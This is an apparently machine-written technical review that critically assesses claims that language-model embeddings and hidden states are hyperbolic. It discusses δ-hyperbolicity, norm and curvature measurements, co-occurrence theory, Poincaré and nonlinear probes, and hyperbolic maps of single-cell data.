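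The error of a fitted tree is easier to interpret than δ because it measures how much the distances must change to fit the tree. It also needs a matched null for comparison, since even a simple star-shaped tree fits random points in 4,096 dimensions to within a few percent.

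## Do ordinary language models arrange concepts in a hyperbolic way?

Language models such as LLaMA and Gemma compute in flat space and are not trained to arrange concepts in a tree. Yang and colleagues, who developed the fine-tuning method HypLoRA, nevertheless concluded that the token embeddings of these models have "strong hyperbolic characteristics", because δ_rel values are low and common tokens tend to lie nearer the origin than rare ones. HELM's developers, He and colleagues, also measured negative curvature. All three patterns can occur in data with no hierarchy, so each measurement needs to be compared with the same measurement on such data.

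### Low δ_rel in token embeddings

Yang and colleagues computed δ_rel for each problem in four collections of maths problems, using the straight-line distances between the embeddings of the problem's tokens. The averages ranged from 0.06 to 0.12, which they compared with 0.99 for a sphere, 0.62 for random graphs and 0 for trees. But the sphere and graph values are based on distances along the surface or the links, which can give a δ_rel of up to 1, while straight-line distances in flat space can't give a δ_rel above 0.586.

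A structureless cloud of random points is a fairer comparison. The last column of the table gives estimates of δ_rel for clouds of 50 to 100 points, about the number of tokens in a maths problem. The points have as many coordinates as the model's vectors and are spread equally in every direction.

| Model | Coordinates per token | δ_rel, token embeddings | δ_rel, random cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 4,096 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
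| LLaMA-7B | 4,096 | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5,120 | 0.08 to 0.10 | about 0.05 |
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The real embeddings score no lower than the random cloud, so these values are not evidence of a tree. They do not rule one out either, because real embeddings spread further in some directions than in others, which raises the score expected by chance. If the tokens effectively filled only 1,000 dimensions, a comparable random cloud would score about 0.10 to 0.11. A proper test would compare the embeddings with random clouds that have the same covariance, as Quigley did for older word vectors. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison.

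They checked the method on data of known shape by using a small graph neural network to place several reference graphs in flat space. Graphs with a lower δ tended to produce embeddings with a lower δ. This shows that a tree can produce a low δ, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

By the same measure, the hidden states in the last layer are less tree-like than the token embeddings. Across five test sets, δ_rel was 0.22 to 0.31 for Gemma-7B and 0.16 to 0.17 for Gemma3-4B. Fine-tuning with HypLoRA lowered δ_rel on four of the five sets in each model. Yang and colleagues think this shows that their method strengthens a hierarchy that helps with reasoning.

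The accuracy figures for Gemma3-4B don't support that link. HypLoRA's largest gain over ordinary LoRA on these five sets was 6 percentage points, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where δ_rel was almost the same for the two methods (0.20 and 0.21). On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, δ_rel was lower with HypLoRA (0.12 against 0.16), but accuracy was 0.2 points worse.

### Common tokens near the origin

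Yang and colleagues also compared the norms of token embeddings for four groups of words. The frequencies in the table are average counts for LLaMA3-8B, and the last four columns show average norms.

| Words | Frequency | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to, in, have, that, and, is, for | 4,937 | 0.951 | 1.027 | 0.353 | 3.160 |
| how, much, many, time, cost | 2,710 | 1.222 | 1.429 | 0.456 | 3.561 |
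| animal, fruit, number, color, size | 293 | 1.325 | 1.494 | 0.499 | 3.765 |
| dog, cow, apple, banana, 380, 480, purple, red, medium, small, large | 97 | 1.364 | 1.501 | 0.569 | 3.998 |

The average norm rises from each group to the next in all four models. Yang and colleagues read this as a hierarchy, with abstract words near the centre and specific ones further out. But the words in each group are also rarer than those in the group before it, so word frequency could produce the same order.

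Most of the increase also comes from words such as "to" and "how", which don't name categories and so have no place in the hierarchy. Only the last two groups contain pairs such as "fruit" and "apple", where the second word names a kind of the first. In LLaMA-13B, the average norms of these two groups differ by just 0.007. In both LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, the norms of all the specific words fall within the range of the category words' norms.

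Frequency explains much of what remains. If a token's norm depended only on the logarithm of its frequency, the norm would rise from the category words to the specific words by about 0.06 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.20 in Gemma-7B. These predictions use the slope between the function words and the category words. The actual increases are 0.07 and 0.23. For LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, the predicted increases are 0.10 and 0.13, but the actual increases are only 0.04 and 0.01. The calculation is rough because it uses so few words, but it suggests that generality explains little beyond frequency.

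Yang and colleagues also try to connect word frequencies to hyperbolic space through a power law. In their data, the number of tokens that occur k times is roughly proportional to k^(−1.9). Suppose that frequency falls exponentially with distance r from the centre, so that k = e^(−r). The power law then implies that the number of tokens at distance r grows like e^(0.9r), and hyperbolic space provides exponentially growing room of this kind. (Their printed derivation has the number of tokens shrinking with distance, which would give an exponent below 1.)

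The weakness of this argument is that r is minus the logarithm of a word's frequency, not a measured distance. Any collection of words with power-law frequencies would therefore pass, whatever the words mean. Even a text shuffled into nonsense would pass, because shuffling leaves every frequency unchanged. The measured norms also don't show that the words need more room than flat space provides. In LLaMA3-8B, the average norm of the specific words is 61 percent larger than that of the function words, and enlarging the radius of a ball by 61 percent in 4,096 flat dimensions multiplies its volume by a number with 850 digits. Yang and colleagues caution that a power law does not guarantee a hierarchy, and that the link between frequency and norm is only a correlation.

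Quigley's experiments with shuffled text showed that frequency and norm can also lower δ_rel. Hubs, words with links to very many others, probably explain part of the effect. When Quigley linked each of 2,000 words in the published GloVe vectors, at their original lengths, to its 15 nearest neighbours, one word had 1,553 links, compared with an average maximum of 386 in the random clouds. A graph like this resembles a star, which has a δ of 0 even without any levels of generality. Quigley suspects that the hubs are the words closest to the average vector, but has not identified them. Applying the shuffling test to LLaMA would require training a language model on shuffled text.

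### Negative curvature in neighbour graphs

To motivate HELM, He and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through several ordinary language models. They linked each token's final-layer vector to its nearest neighbours and computed the Ollivier–Ricci curvature of the resulting graph. Most tokens had negative curvature, and the values varied widely. The researchers took the negative values as a sign of hierarchy and the variation as a reason to give each of HELM's experts its own curvature.

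They define curvature slightly differently from Quigley. In the picture of two piles of sand, all the sand around a token lies on its neighbours and none on the token itself, and they measure the work of moving it in steps along the graph. For a link in a tree where every node has D neighbours, this gives

κ = −2 + 4/D,

or −2/3 when D is 3 and −1.8 when D is 20.

A random graph can also have these values. If each node in a very large graph has 20 neighbours chosen at random, two linked nodes almost never share a neighbour and short loops are rare, so the surroundings of a typical link look like part of a tree. Such a link's curvature is also about −1.8, though no node is more general than another. Negative curvature therefore shows that linked tokens have few neighbours in common, which can happen with or without a hierarchy.

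The measured curvature also depends on the number of neighbours and the number of points, so it needs to be compared with the curvature of random points linked in the same way. He et al. describe no such comparison. In Quigley's tests on GloVe and Word2Vec, the average curvature was positive and higher than in the random point clouds. Quigley used different vectors and a different definition of curvature, so this result does not contradict the negative values, but it shows that the sign of the curvature means little without a baseline.

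The spread of κ values does not determine which curvatures a hyperbolic model should use, because κ has no units and the curvature parameter c depends on the unit of length. Converting κ into c would require the size of the neighbourhoods and an argument that the data lie on a smooth curved surface.

### A map of hidden states with impossible values

A different group, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), reported the most extensive measurements in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They studied ten Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about mathematics, programming, pronouns and common misconceptions. For each prompt and layer, they drew 2,000 sets of four tokens and computed a relative δ, which gave 818,904 measurements.

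The paper reports that the values rise to a plateau in the middle layers and drop near the output. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers for all four kinds of prompt, and between 0.549 and 0.676 in the final layer. Final-layer medians for the six larger models ranged from 0.405 to 0.694. The paper interprets the drop as a shift towards a more tree-like arrangement.

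The procedure they describe cannot have produced these numbers. They state that they used straight-line distances and divided δ by the diameter, without the factor of 2. The result can then be at most 0.293, or 0.5 for any other distance that obeys the triangle inequality. With the factor of 2, the maximum for straight-line distances would be 0.586, still far below the plateau.

The absolute values are therefore not evidence of how tree-like the hidden states are. The differences between layers and models are also hard to interpret without knowing what the program calculated. For example, programming prompts had a final-layer median of 0.676 in the base Qwen model and 0.438 in the version specialised for code. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a similar gap in text that the models generated themselves, so the program does detect some consistent difference between the two models, but it is unknown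 whether they differ in how tree-like their hidden states are.

### Hierarchy from words that occur together

Better evidence of hierarchy comes from a study that uses neither δ nor hyperbolic space. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that related words tend to appear near each other in text. They measure this for words i and j with

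M = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. M is 0 if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2. Training word2vec gives each word a vector so that the dot product of two vectors is approximately M.

Nava and Wyart calculated M from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving more weight to closer ones. They matched 11,735 WordNet concepts to single words, leaving out words whose sense was unclear. To turn WordNet into a tree, they gave each concept only the parent with the longest route to the root, which for dog means canine rather than domestic animal. The average M then fell with tree distance d approximately as

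f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d).

The fitted value of M was 0.57 for a concept and its parent, 0.17 for two siblings and 0.014 for concepts four steps apart. M also fell with distance among pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth, so the ancestor's depth alone doesn't explain the pattern.

Nava and Wyart derive the arrangement of the vectors from this assumption alone. For example, a hierarchy might have organism at the root, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. The principal components of its seven vectors are the directions along which the vectors spread most, measured from the origin.

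1. All seven concepts have the same sign on the first component.
2. The second separates the plant branch from the animal branch, giving them opposite signs.
3. The next two separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

The proof uses the tree's symmetry. Every concept outside a branch is equally far from matching concepts on the branch's two sides. If those sides have opposite signs, their effects on the outside concept cancel, so each split forms a pattern confined to its own branch. Larger branches contain more concepts that reinforce the pattern, and their splits account for at least as much of the spread as those of smaller branches. With the fitted f, the first component accounts for 25 percent of the vectors' total squared length, the plant–animal split for 20 percent, and the two finer splits for 13 percent each.

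### Testing the theory on Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested this on 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root concepts. They compared the leading principal components of the real vectors with those the theory predicts, then repeated the comparison after shuffling the vectors among the words. Word2vec-style vectors matched the theory much better before shuffling than after. This is a fairly easy test, because Nava and Wyart computed these vectors directly from M.

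Gemma 2B is a harder test because its vectors were not built from a table of co-occurrences. In its last step, a language model compares its final hidden state with one vector for each possible next token, called an unembedding vector. Gemma's unembedding vectors also matched the theory well. The match did not depend on the exact formula for f, and it held up against a control that shuffled vectors only within each 15-word tree. This control keeps the same vectors in each tree and destroys only their order in the hierarchy.

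In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, hidden states for single words matched the theory better than shuffled ones did, but much less closely than the unembedding vectors did. The theory doesn't cover how a transformer learns or how context determines the meaning of an ambiguous word.

The account offers a simpler explanation for an earlier finding. Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents bird as the vector for animal plus a perpendicular vector for what distinguishes birds from other animals. They argued that this would let a model change bird to fish without affecting whether the thing is an animal. Nava and Wyart found the same nearly perpendicular pattern in vectors they generated from f alone, so the pattern is not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchy. They also say that usefulness does not drive the arrangement. Their results don't establish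 that, because they show that co-occurrence can produce the pattern but not how a trained model uses it.

### Branches without tree distances

The fitted formula also predicts the distance between vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product, so here it equals 2(f(0) − f(d)).

| Distance in the tree | Dot product | Distance between vectors | Squared distance |
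|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.67 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.90 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.96 | 3.84 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.98 | 3.91 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.98 | 3.93 |

Concepts that are more steps apart in the tree have vectors that are farther apart, but the distances level off almost immediately. Going from one step to two adds 0.23 to the distance between vectors, while all the steps beyond the fourth add less than 0.01 combined. In a hyperbolic layout of a tree, concepts on separate branches keep getting farther apart as the branches get longer. Squaring the distances doesn't recover the tree distances either, though it would if each edge had its own perpendicular axis.

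Every concept in this arrangement has the same squared length, f(0) = 1.967, so general concepts are as far from the origin as specific ones. Only the directions of the vectors encode the hierarchy. A model could therefore represent the branches of a taxonomy even if the norms of its token embeddings reflected only word frequency.

The formula also shows why δ_rel is a poor test for such a hierarchy. If the words of a large tree followed f exactly, δ_rel would be about 0.11, so a perfectly ordered taxonomy could score higher than a random cloud of points in 4,096 dimensions. The largest departures from a tree metric come from groups such as three words in a row along a branch and a fourth far away, because the levelling-off shrinks long distances much more than short ones.

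In real text, the dot products of individual word pairs also vary around the average. For concepts four steps apart, the expected dot product is so close to zero that this variation can easily hide the difference between a distant relative and an unrelated word. Raw distances are therefore most informative about close relatives. Recovering longer tree distances requires transforming the vectors, and researchers usually learn the transformation by training a probe.

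## Do hyperbolic probes find hierarchy that linear probes miss?

A probe estimates one property, such as the distance between two words in a tree, from a network's hidden states without changing the network. A linear probe can only rotate, stretch or drop directions in those states before measuring Euclidean distance. If a hyperbolic probe recovers the tree more accurately from the same states, the network may represent the tree hyperbolically. The improvement may also come from the probe being nonlinear, in which case a nonlinear probe in Euclidean space might do just as well.

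### The structural probe

Much of this work uses grammar, because linguists have already drawn trees for large collections of sentences. In "the dog chased a small cat", "chased" is the root. "Dog" and "cat" attach to it, "the" attaches to "dog", and "a" and "small" attach to "cat". "Dog" and "cat" are two steps apart in the tree, although three words separate them in the sentence, and "the" and "small" are four steps apart in the tree.

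Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain these distances. Their probe multiplies each word's hidden state h by a learned matrix B and predicts the tree distance between words i and j as

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the true distances for all pairs of words, with the same B for every sentence. A second probe predicts a word's depth as ‖Bh‖². Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because it worked better in practice. Coenen and colleagues later gave a reason: squared flat distances can represent any tree exactly.

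Hewitt and Manning score the probe by connecting the words of a new sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting the share of true links it contains. The probe found 79.8 percent of the links using hidden states from layer 7 of BERT-base, while linking each word to the next finds 48.9 percent. It found only 26.8 percent using word vectors that ignore context, so it cannot recover the grammar by itself. The probe's accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 to 128 dimensions.

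The context-free vectors came from ELMo. Both ELMo and BERT date from 2018. ELMo is a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced, and BERT was trained to fill in missing words rather than continue a text. Results on these models may not hold for today's much larger text generators.

### The Poincaré probe

In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021), Chen, Fu and colleagues (a different group from HyboNet's) kept the task and the squared distances but replaced Euclidean space with hyperbolic space.

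1. Multiply each hidden state by a matrix P, which reduces BERT's 768 dimensions to 64.
2. Send the result into the Poincaré ball with the exponential map at the centre.
3. Multiply by a second matrix, Q, using a tangent-space layer.
4. Square the hyperbolic distance between each pair of words and compare it with their distance in the tree.

As in other tangent-space networks, the maps between the two matrices cancel, so the first three steps are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, QP, and then applying one exponential map. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Q is redundant in theory but keep it for numerical stability. Their probe has about 53,000 parameters for base BERT, compared with 590,000 for the full-sized flat probe.

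The table gives the percentage of links that each distance probe found and how often each depth probe identified the sentence's root. The first two rows are controls that contain little or no information about grammar.

| Vectors | Links, flat | Links, Poincaré | Root, flat | Root, Poincaré |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, no context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
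| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| BERT base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| BERT large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| BERT large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 91.7 |

On the trained networks, the Poincaré probe finds 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points more links than the flat probe. On the controls it finds slightly fewer, so it is not simply better at fitting trees that aren't there. It also does better on long sentences, which tend to have deeper trees, and on types of grammatical link that usually span many words. Chen and colleagues suggest that flat probes underestimate how much BERT represents about deep syntax, but they do not conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

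With squared distances, 64 flat dimensions can hold the exact tree of any sentence of up to 65 words, so a lack of room in flat space cannot explain the hyperbolic probe's gain. The flat probe falls short because no single matrix turns BERT's hidden states into that exact layout. This leaves open whether the extra accuracy requires a hyperbolic formula or just a nonlinear one.

### The same gain in flat space

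The most useful comparison is in an appendix to the same paper. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of flat probe, each built from two matrices with a different simple nonlinear function between them.

| Probe | BERT base, layer 7 | ELMo, no context | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, two matrices, no nonlinearity | 79.9 | 26.7 | 18.7 |
| Flat, ReLU | 84.0 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| Flat, sigmoid | 84.5 | 29.8 | 22.0 |
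| Flat, tanh | 84.0 | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| Poincaré | 83.7 | 25.8 | 19.9 |

All three nonlinear flat probes match the Poincaré probe on BERT. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances is also the same, at 0.88. The Poincaré probe is slightly more selective. It scores 57.9 points higher on BERT than on context-free vectors, compared with a gap of about 54.5 points for the nonlinear flat probes. The appendix does not break down the flat probes' scores by sentence length, so it is unclear whether they also match the Poincaré probe's gains on long sentences.

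White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, got a similar improvement without adding any parameters. They replaced the squared distance s = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with

2 − 2e^(−s/(2σ²)),

where σ sets the scale. This "radial basis function" (RBF) version found 2.6 to 8.4 percentage points more links than the linear probe in six languages, using the last layer of a multilingual BERT. Unlike hyperbolic distance, the new distance cannot grow beyond 2, which makes it good at picking out neighbours but poor at ranking distant words. The correlation with true distances rose in three languages and fell in the other three. The paper's printed training formula uses unsquared distances, which may have handicapped the linear probe. A simplified version by Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also did better than a linear probe on BERT.

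Not every nonlinear probe beats a linear one. White and colleagues' sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six languages, and their polynomial kernel did worse in four. They suggest that the RBF kernel works because it resembles the formula BERT's attention uses to compare words. If so, its advantage would come from how transformers work rather than from the structure of trees.

Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature of their 64-dimensional probe. It did best at about −1 and approached the flat probe's scores as the curvature went to zero. This test cannot separate the effect of curvature from that of nonlinearity, because the exponential map also becomes linear in that limit.

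Among their two-dimensional probes trained on distance and depth together, the flat version found 24.3 percent of links, while hyperbolic versions found 38.7 percent at c = 0.1 and 40.5 percent at c = 1. Almost all of the improvement was already present at c = 0.1, where the space is only slightly curved. If the probe meets its training targets, a word at depth 9 lies 3 units from the centre. The circumference of a circle with that radius is only 16 percent longer at c = 0.1 than in flat space, but more than three times as long at c = 1. Such a slight curvature seems unlikely to account for a jump of 14 points, so the two kinds of probe may also differ in how easily they train.

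### Reasoning models in their last layers

Raj's *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* (2026), a short workshop paper, moved the comparison to newer models and from grammar to logic. Raj probed two models with 7 billion parameters: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is trained to write out its reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a standard assistant. Both have 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 dimensions. Raj used 1,000 logic puzzles from PrOntoQA, each requiring one to five deductions in a row.

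Raj reports the settings and scores in *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*. Each probe maps hidden states into a five-dimensional space, either flat or hyperbolic with c = 0.5, and learns to predict the number of deductions between two points in the reasoning. Raj tested eight layers with five-fold cross-validation, so each problem is in the test set once. The table shows the results at layer 27. Error is the average difference between predicted and true distances.

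| Model | Correlation, flat | Correlation, hyperbolic | Error, flat | Error, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (standard) | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.139 | 0.104 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.488 | 0.967 | 0.562 | 0.090 |

In the reasoning model, the flat probe's correlation was about 0.97 up to layer 21, then fell to 0.842 at layer 23, rose to 0.906 at layer 25 and dropped to 0.488 at layer 27. The hyperbolic probe's correlation stayed above 0.90 throughout, so the last layer still contains the order of the deductions, in a form that this flat probe could not recover.

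This gap is much larger than the one on BERT, but the task's targets are simple chains without branches, which fit on a straight line in either space. Raj argues that the advantage must therefore come from how the model arranges its hidden states. That may be true, but the arrangement need not be a hierarchy, since hyperbolic space's exponential growth in volume doesn't help place six points on a line.

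Raj's explanation is that the reasoning model compresses its hidden states near the output. Between layers 25 and 27, their effective number of dimensions fell from 45.5 to 25.8, and their average length fell by 41 percent. But 25.8 dimensions is far more than a chain needs. Over the same layers, the variation in length roughly tripled, which could impair a flat probe that is sensitive to length. Raj added normalisation and a rescaling of distances to keep training stable, but it is unclear from the account whether both probes had them. The account also includes no results from a nonlinear flat probe, shuffled labels or an intervention on the model.

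The choice of tokens mattered as much as the geometry. At layer 27 of the reasoning model, a hyperbolic probe reached a correlation of 0.871 when it used only words such as "wait" and "therefore", compared with 0.390 when it averaged over all tokens.

### Trees that linear probes find

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, used real trees and purely linear probes. They gave models a drawing of a binary tree with up to seven randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path between two nodes or through three nodes. They tested three reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and three chat models of similar sizes.

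Dawes and colleagues took the hidden states of the node numbers in the model's final answer and reduced them to their ten leading principal components. One probe maps these components into two to five dimensions, where ordinary unsquared distance should match distance in the tree. Another probe finds the direction that best predicts depth.

In the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the best distance probe had a mean squared error of 0.40, or a typical error of about 0.6 steps for distances between one and four, and did better than the same probe scored against shuffled nodes. Depth was harder to predict. At the layer the paper selected, the depth correlation was at most 0.42 in any of the six models. When Dawes and colleagues tested the probes on trees with three or four levels below the root, distance predictions still correlated strongly with the true distances, but the depth correlation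 was only 0.2 to 0.3.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they then removed the distance probe's five dimensions and the depth direction from every hidden state at layer 31, and had the model redo the problems it had previously got right. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six leading principal components of the model's written reasoning. Removing six random dimensions lowered accuracy much less.

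The subspace matters to the task, but perhaps not because it contains the tree. The subspace lies within the ten directions in which the node tokens vary most, and these probably also contain other information, such as the node's number. Removing the six leading components of the node tokens did even more damage than removing the subspace. A stricter control would remove six random directions from the same ten.

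Dawes and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another language model judged which earlier steps each step of a solution depended on, and the probes had to recover the resulting graph. The last four columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the probed model lost on problems it had originally solved.

| 14B model | Distance correlation | Depth correlation | Random removed | Distance removed | Depth removed | Both removed |
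|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.49 | 2.75 | 5.49 | 3.02 | 4.40 |
| Chat | 0.26 | 0.52 | 6.23 | 33.77 | 18.36 | 39.02 |

With a correlation of 0.29, the probe explains only about 8 percent of the variation in distance. The reasoning model's losses of 5.49 and 2.75 points correspond to about 20 and 10 problems out of 364. Removing both sets of directions harmed that model less than removing the distance directions alone. The chat model's losses are too large to be noise, but Dawes and colleagues attribute them to a more fragile computation rather than a stronger hierarchy.

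On a separate test of finding common ancestors in trees, the 14B reasoning model kept 52 percent of its correct answers after the removal, compared with 73 percent after a random removal. But it also correctly answered more of the questions it had previously missed, so its overall accuracy did not change.

These results show that a linear probe can find some hierarchy in reasoning models, even with unsquared distances, which suit flat space less well. But the probe may still miss some. Using more than ten principal components improved the probes, and trees of seven nodes are too small to cause much distortion in flat space. Dawes and colleagues say hyperbolic probes took at least four times as many training steps and were more sensitive to settings, but they give no scores for them.

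### Hyperbolic guidance during reasoning

Two systems from 2026 use hyperbolic representations to influence a model's reasoning, and both include a flat version for comparison. *HyperGuide* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) treats the possible continuations of a solution as a branching tree. A small network places each partial solution in a 64-dimensional Poincaré ball and predicts the direction of a promising next step. The language model receives that direction as an extra vector.

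With Qwen2.5-7B, HyperGuide solved 77.5 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500, the flat version solved 74.4 percent, and the language model trained without the extra vector solved 70.4 percent. On programming problems, the scores were 24.4, 20.0 and 20.8 percent, respectively. All are averages over three training runs. Liu and colleagues also trained the language model directly on the same ranked steps, without any geometry. In a single run, it scored 74.8 percent on MATH-500 and 22.0 percent on the programming problems, slightly above the flat version's averages.

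They also tested how well the two spaces represented new reasoning trees. Given three partial solutions on different branches, the hyperbolic version correctly identified the closer pair 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent for the flat version and 50 percent for guessing. This is better evidence for hyperbolic space than Raj's chains, because these trees branch and both versions use the same kind of network. However, the result comes from one training run, and the flat version was trained on unsquared distances. Squaring the distances in a finished representation would not change their order, but training on squared distances could produce a different representation.

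Liu and colleagues confirmed that the direction affects the model. Reversing it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4 to 65.2 percent, and replacing it with one from an unrelated problem lowered accuracy to 71.4 percent. They made these changes only in the hyperbolic version, so the test doesn't show that the guidance has to be hyperbolic.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation Has a Geometry*, used both hyperbolic and flat probes to edit models' hidden states. Their method, HEST, trains a probe to sort hidden states by the model's uncertainty about the next token. When the model is very uncertain, HEST shifts its hidden state towards the confident end. Across three models and two sets of maths problems, the hyperbolic version raised average accuracy by 0.50 points over three probes, while a flat version with edits of the same typical size lowered it by 0.21.

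The hyperbolic version did better in all six comparisons, but the differences are small. Zhang and colleagues chose the step length that worked best for the hyperbolic probe and matched the flat edits to it, so the flat version was not tuned separately. Hyperbolic steps also change direction with the hidden state, while every step in the flat probe's space points the same way, but a nonlinear score in flat space could vary the direction too. HEST's probe learns uncertainty rather than tree distance, so even a clear advantage would not show that the model stores a hierarchy hyperbolically.

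### Conditions for a fair comparison

A hyperbolic probe should be compared with a flat probe of equal capacity, including a comparable nonlinearity, because capacity can change the result. When Chen and colleagues added a recurrent layer, which lets a probe combine information from several words, the flat probe's score on context-free vectors rose from 20.1 to 68.4 percent and the Poincaré probe's rose from 19.3 to 74.1 percent. The probes had learned to work out the grammar themselves. Controls with shuffled labels or uninformative vectors can reveal when this happens.

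For branching trees, the flat probe should also predict squared distances. An intervention is needed to tell whether the model uses the structure or merely contains it. The table shows which of these conditions each study meets.

| Study | Comparable nonlinear flat version | Squared flat distances | Shuffled labels or uninformative vectors | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré probe for BERT | yes | yes | yes | no |
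| Reasoning chains | none reported | not needed for chains | none reported | no |
| H-probes | no hyperbolic scores | no | yes | yes, linear only |
| HyperGuide | yes | no | none reported | yes, hyperbolic only |
| HEST | yes | does not predict tree distance | none reported | yes, both |

The BERT study meets the most conditions for comparing tree probes, and in it the hyperbolic probe's accuracy advantage disappears against nonlinear flat probes. HyperGuide's result on branching trees is the strongest reason to keep looking, because the hyperbolic version outperforms a flat version of the same design.

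The survey *What Survives Composition?* (2026) proposes a more specific test for hyperbolic language models. The test would keep word frequency and sentence length fixed while varying the depth of the grammar or the specificity of the concepts. Researchers would record which layers reach a large enough dimensionless radius for curvature to matter, then remove the hyperbolic operations one at a time. A gain that grows with depth and disappears when the corresponding operation is removed would be good evidence that the geometry helps with hierarchy. The same design would suit probes, because the Poincaré probe's advantage on long BERT sentences doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of length.

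## What do hyperbolic maps of neural representations show?

Researchers use probes to test for a tree they have specified in advance, and maps to look for structure without one. To make a map, software places thousands of high-dimensional vectors as points on a page or a disk, and a person looks for groups and branches. A flat page soon runs out of room for the fine branches, so it is hard to keep them visible along with the broad groups. Lamping, Rao and Pirolli (1995), in *A Focus+Context Technique Based on Hyperbolic Geometry for Visualizing Large Hierarchies*, built a tree browser that lays out a hierarchy on the hyperbolic plane and draws the plane as a disk, with the part of interest enlarged. Their browser started from a known tree, whereas newer methods have to find the tree in the vectors.

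Three flat alternatives to those methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. PCA projects the data onto the directions along which they vary most. t-SNE turns distances in the data into probabilities pᵢⱼ, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for other pairs. It gives each pair of points on the page a probability qᵢⱼ proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance between them, and moves the points until the qᵢⱼ match the pᵢⱼ as well as possible. The mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). Distant pairs add almost nothing to this sum, so t-SNE keeps neighbours together, but its maps give little information about how far apart the groups are. UMAP has a similar aim and starts from a graph of near neighbours.

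### Poincaré maps of developing cells

*Poincaré maps for analyzing complex hierarchies in single-cell data* (Klimovskaia, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2020) maps cells from developing animals. Immature cells branch into specialised types, so biologists expect a tree structure. The input for each cell is a flat vector of gene activity.

1. Link each cell to its nearest neighbours, usually 15 to 30 of them, with heavier links for closer cells. If the graph falls into pieces, join them with the shortest possible links.
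2. Compute a similarity for every pair of cells from the whole graph, as P = (I + L)⁻¹. Here I is the identity matrix, and L has each cell's total link weight on its diagonal and minus the link weights elsewhere.
3. Place the cells in the Poincaré disk so that e^(−d/γ), rescaled to add up to 1 for each cell, matches the similarities. Here d is hyperbolic distance and γ sets the scale.
4. If a biologist knows a cell at the root, shift the disk to put that cell at the centre.

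In a chain of three cells with links of weight 1, step 2 gives the first cell a similarity of 0.25 to the middle cell and 0.125 to the last. Cells that lie on many short routes get higher similarities, which tends to bring them towards the middle of the map.

Klimovskaia and colleagues gave each map two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it preserved short distances and one for long distances, and used each method's best result across several settings. On data with simple branching, PCA did well. On two datasets with many branches, a flatworm atlas and a sample of 40,000 cells from the worm *C. elegans*, Poincaré maps beat PCA, t-SNE and UMAP on both scores. On a set of blood cells, UMAP hid a small group of immune cells that Poincaré maps and t-SNE showed.

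The scores use the shortest path through a neighbour graph as the true distance between two cells. This somewhat favours Poincaré maps, which start from such a graph, over PCA and t-SNE, which start from straight-line distances. The flat methods also use different loss functions from Poincaré maps, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of hyperbolic space.

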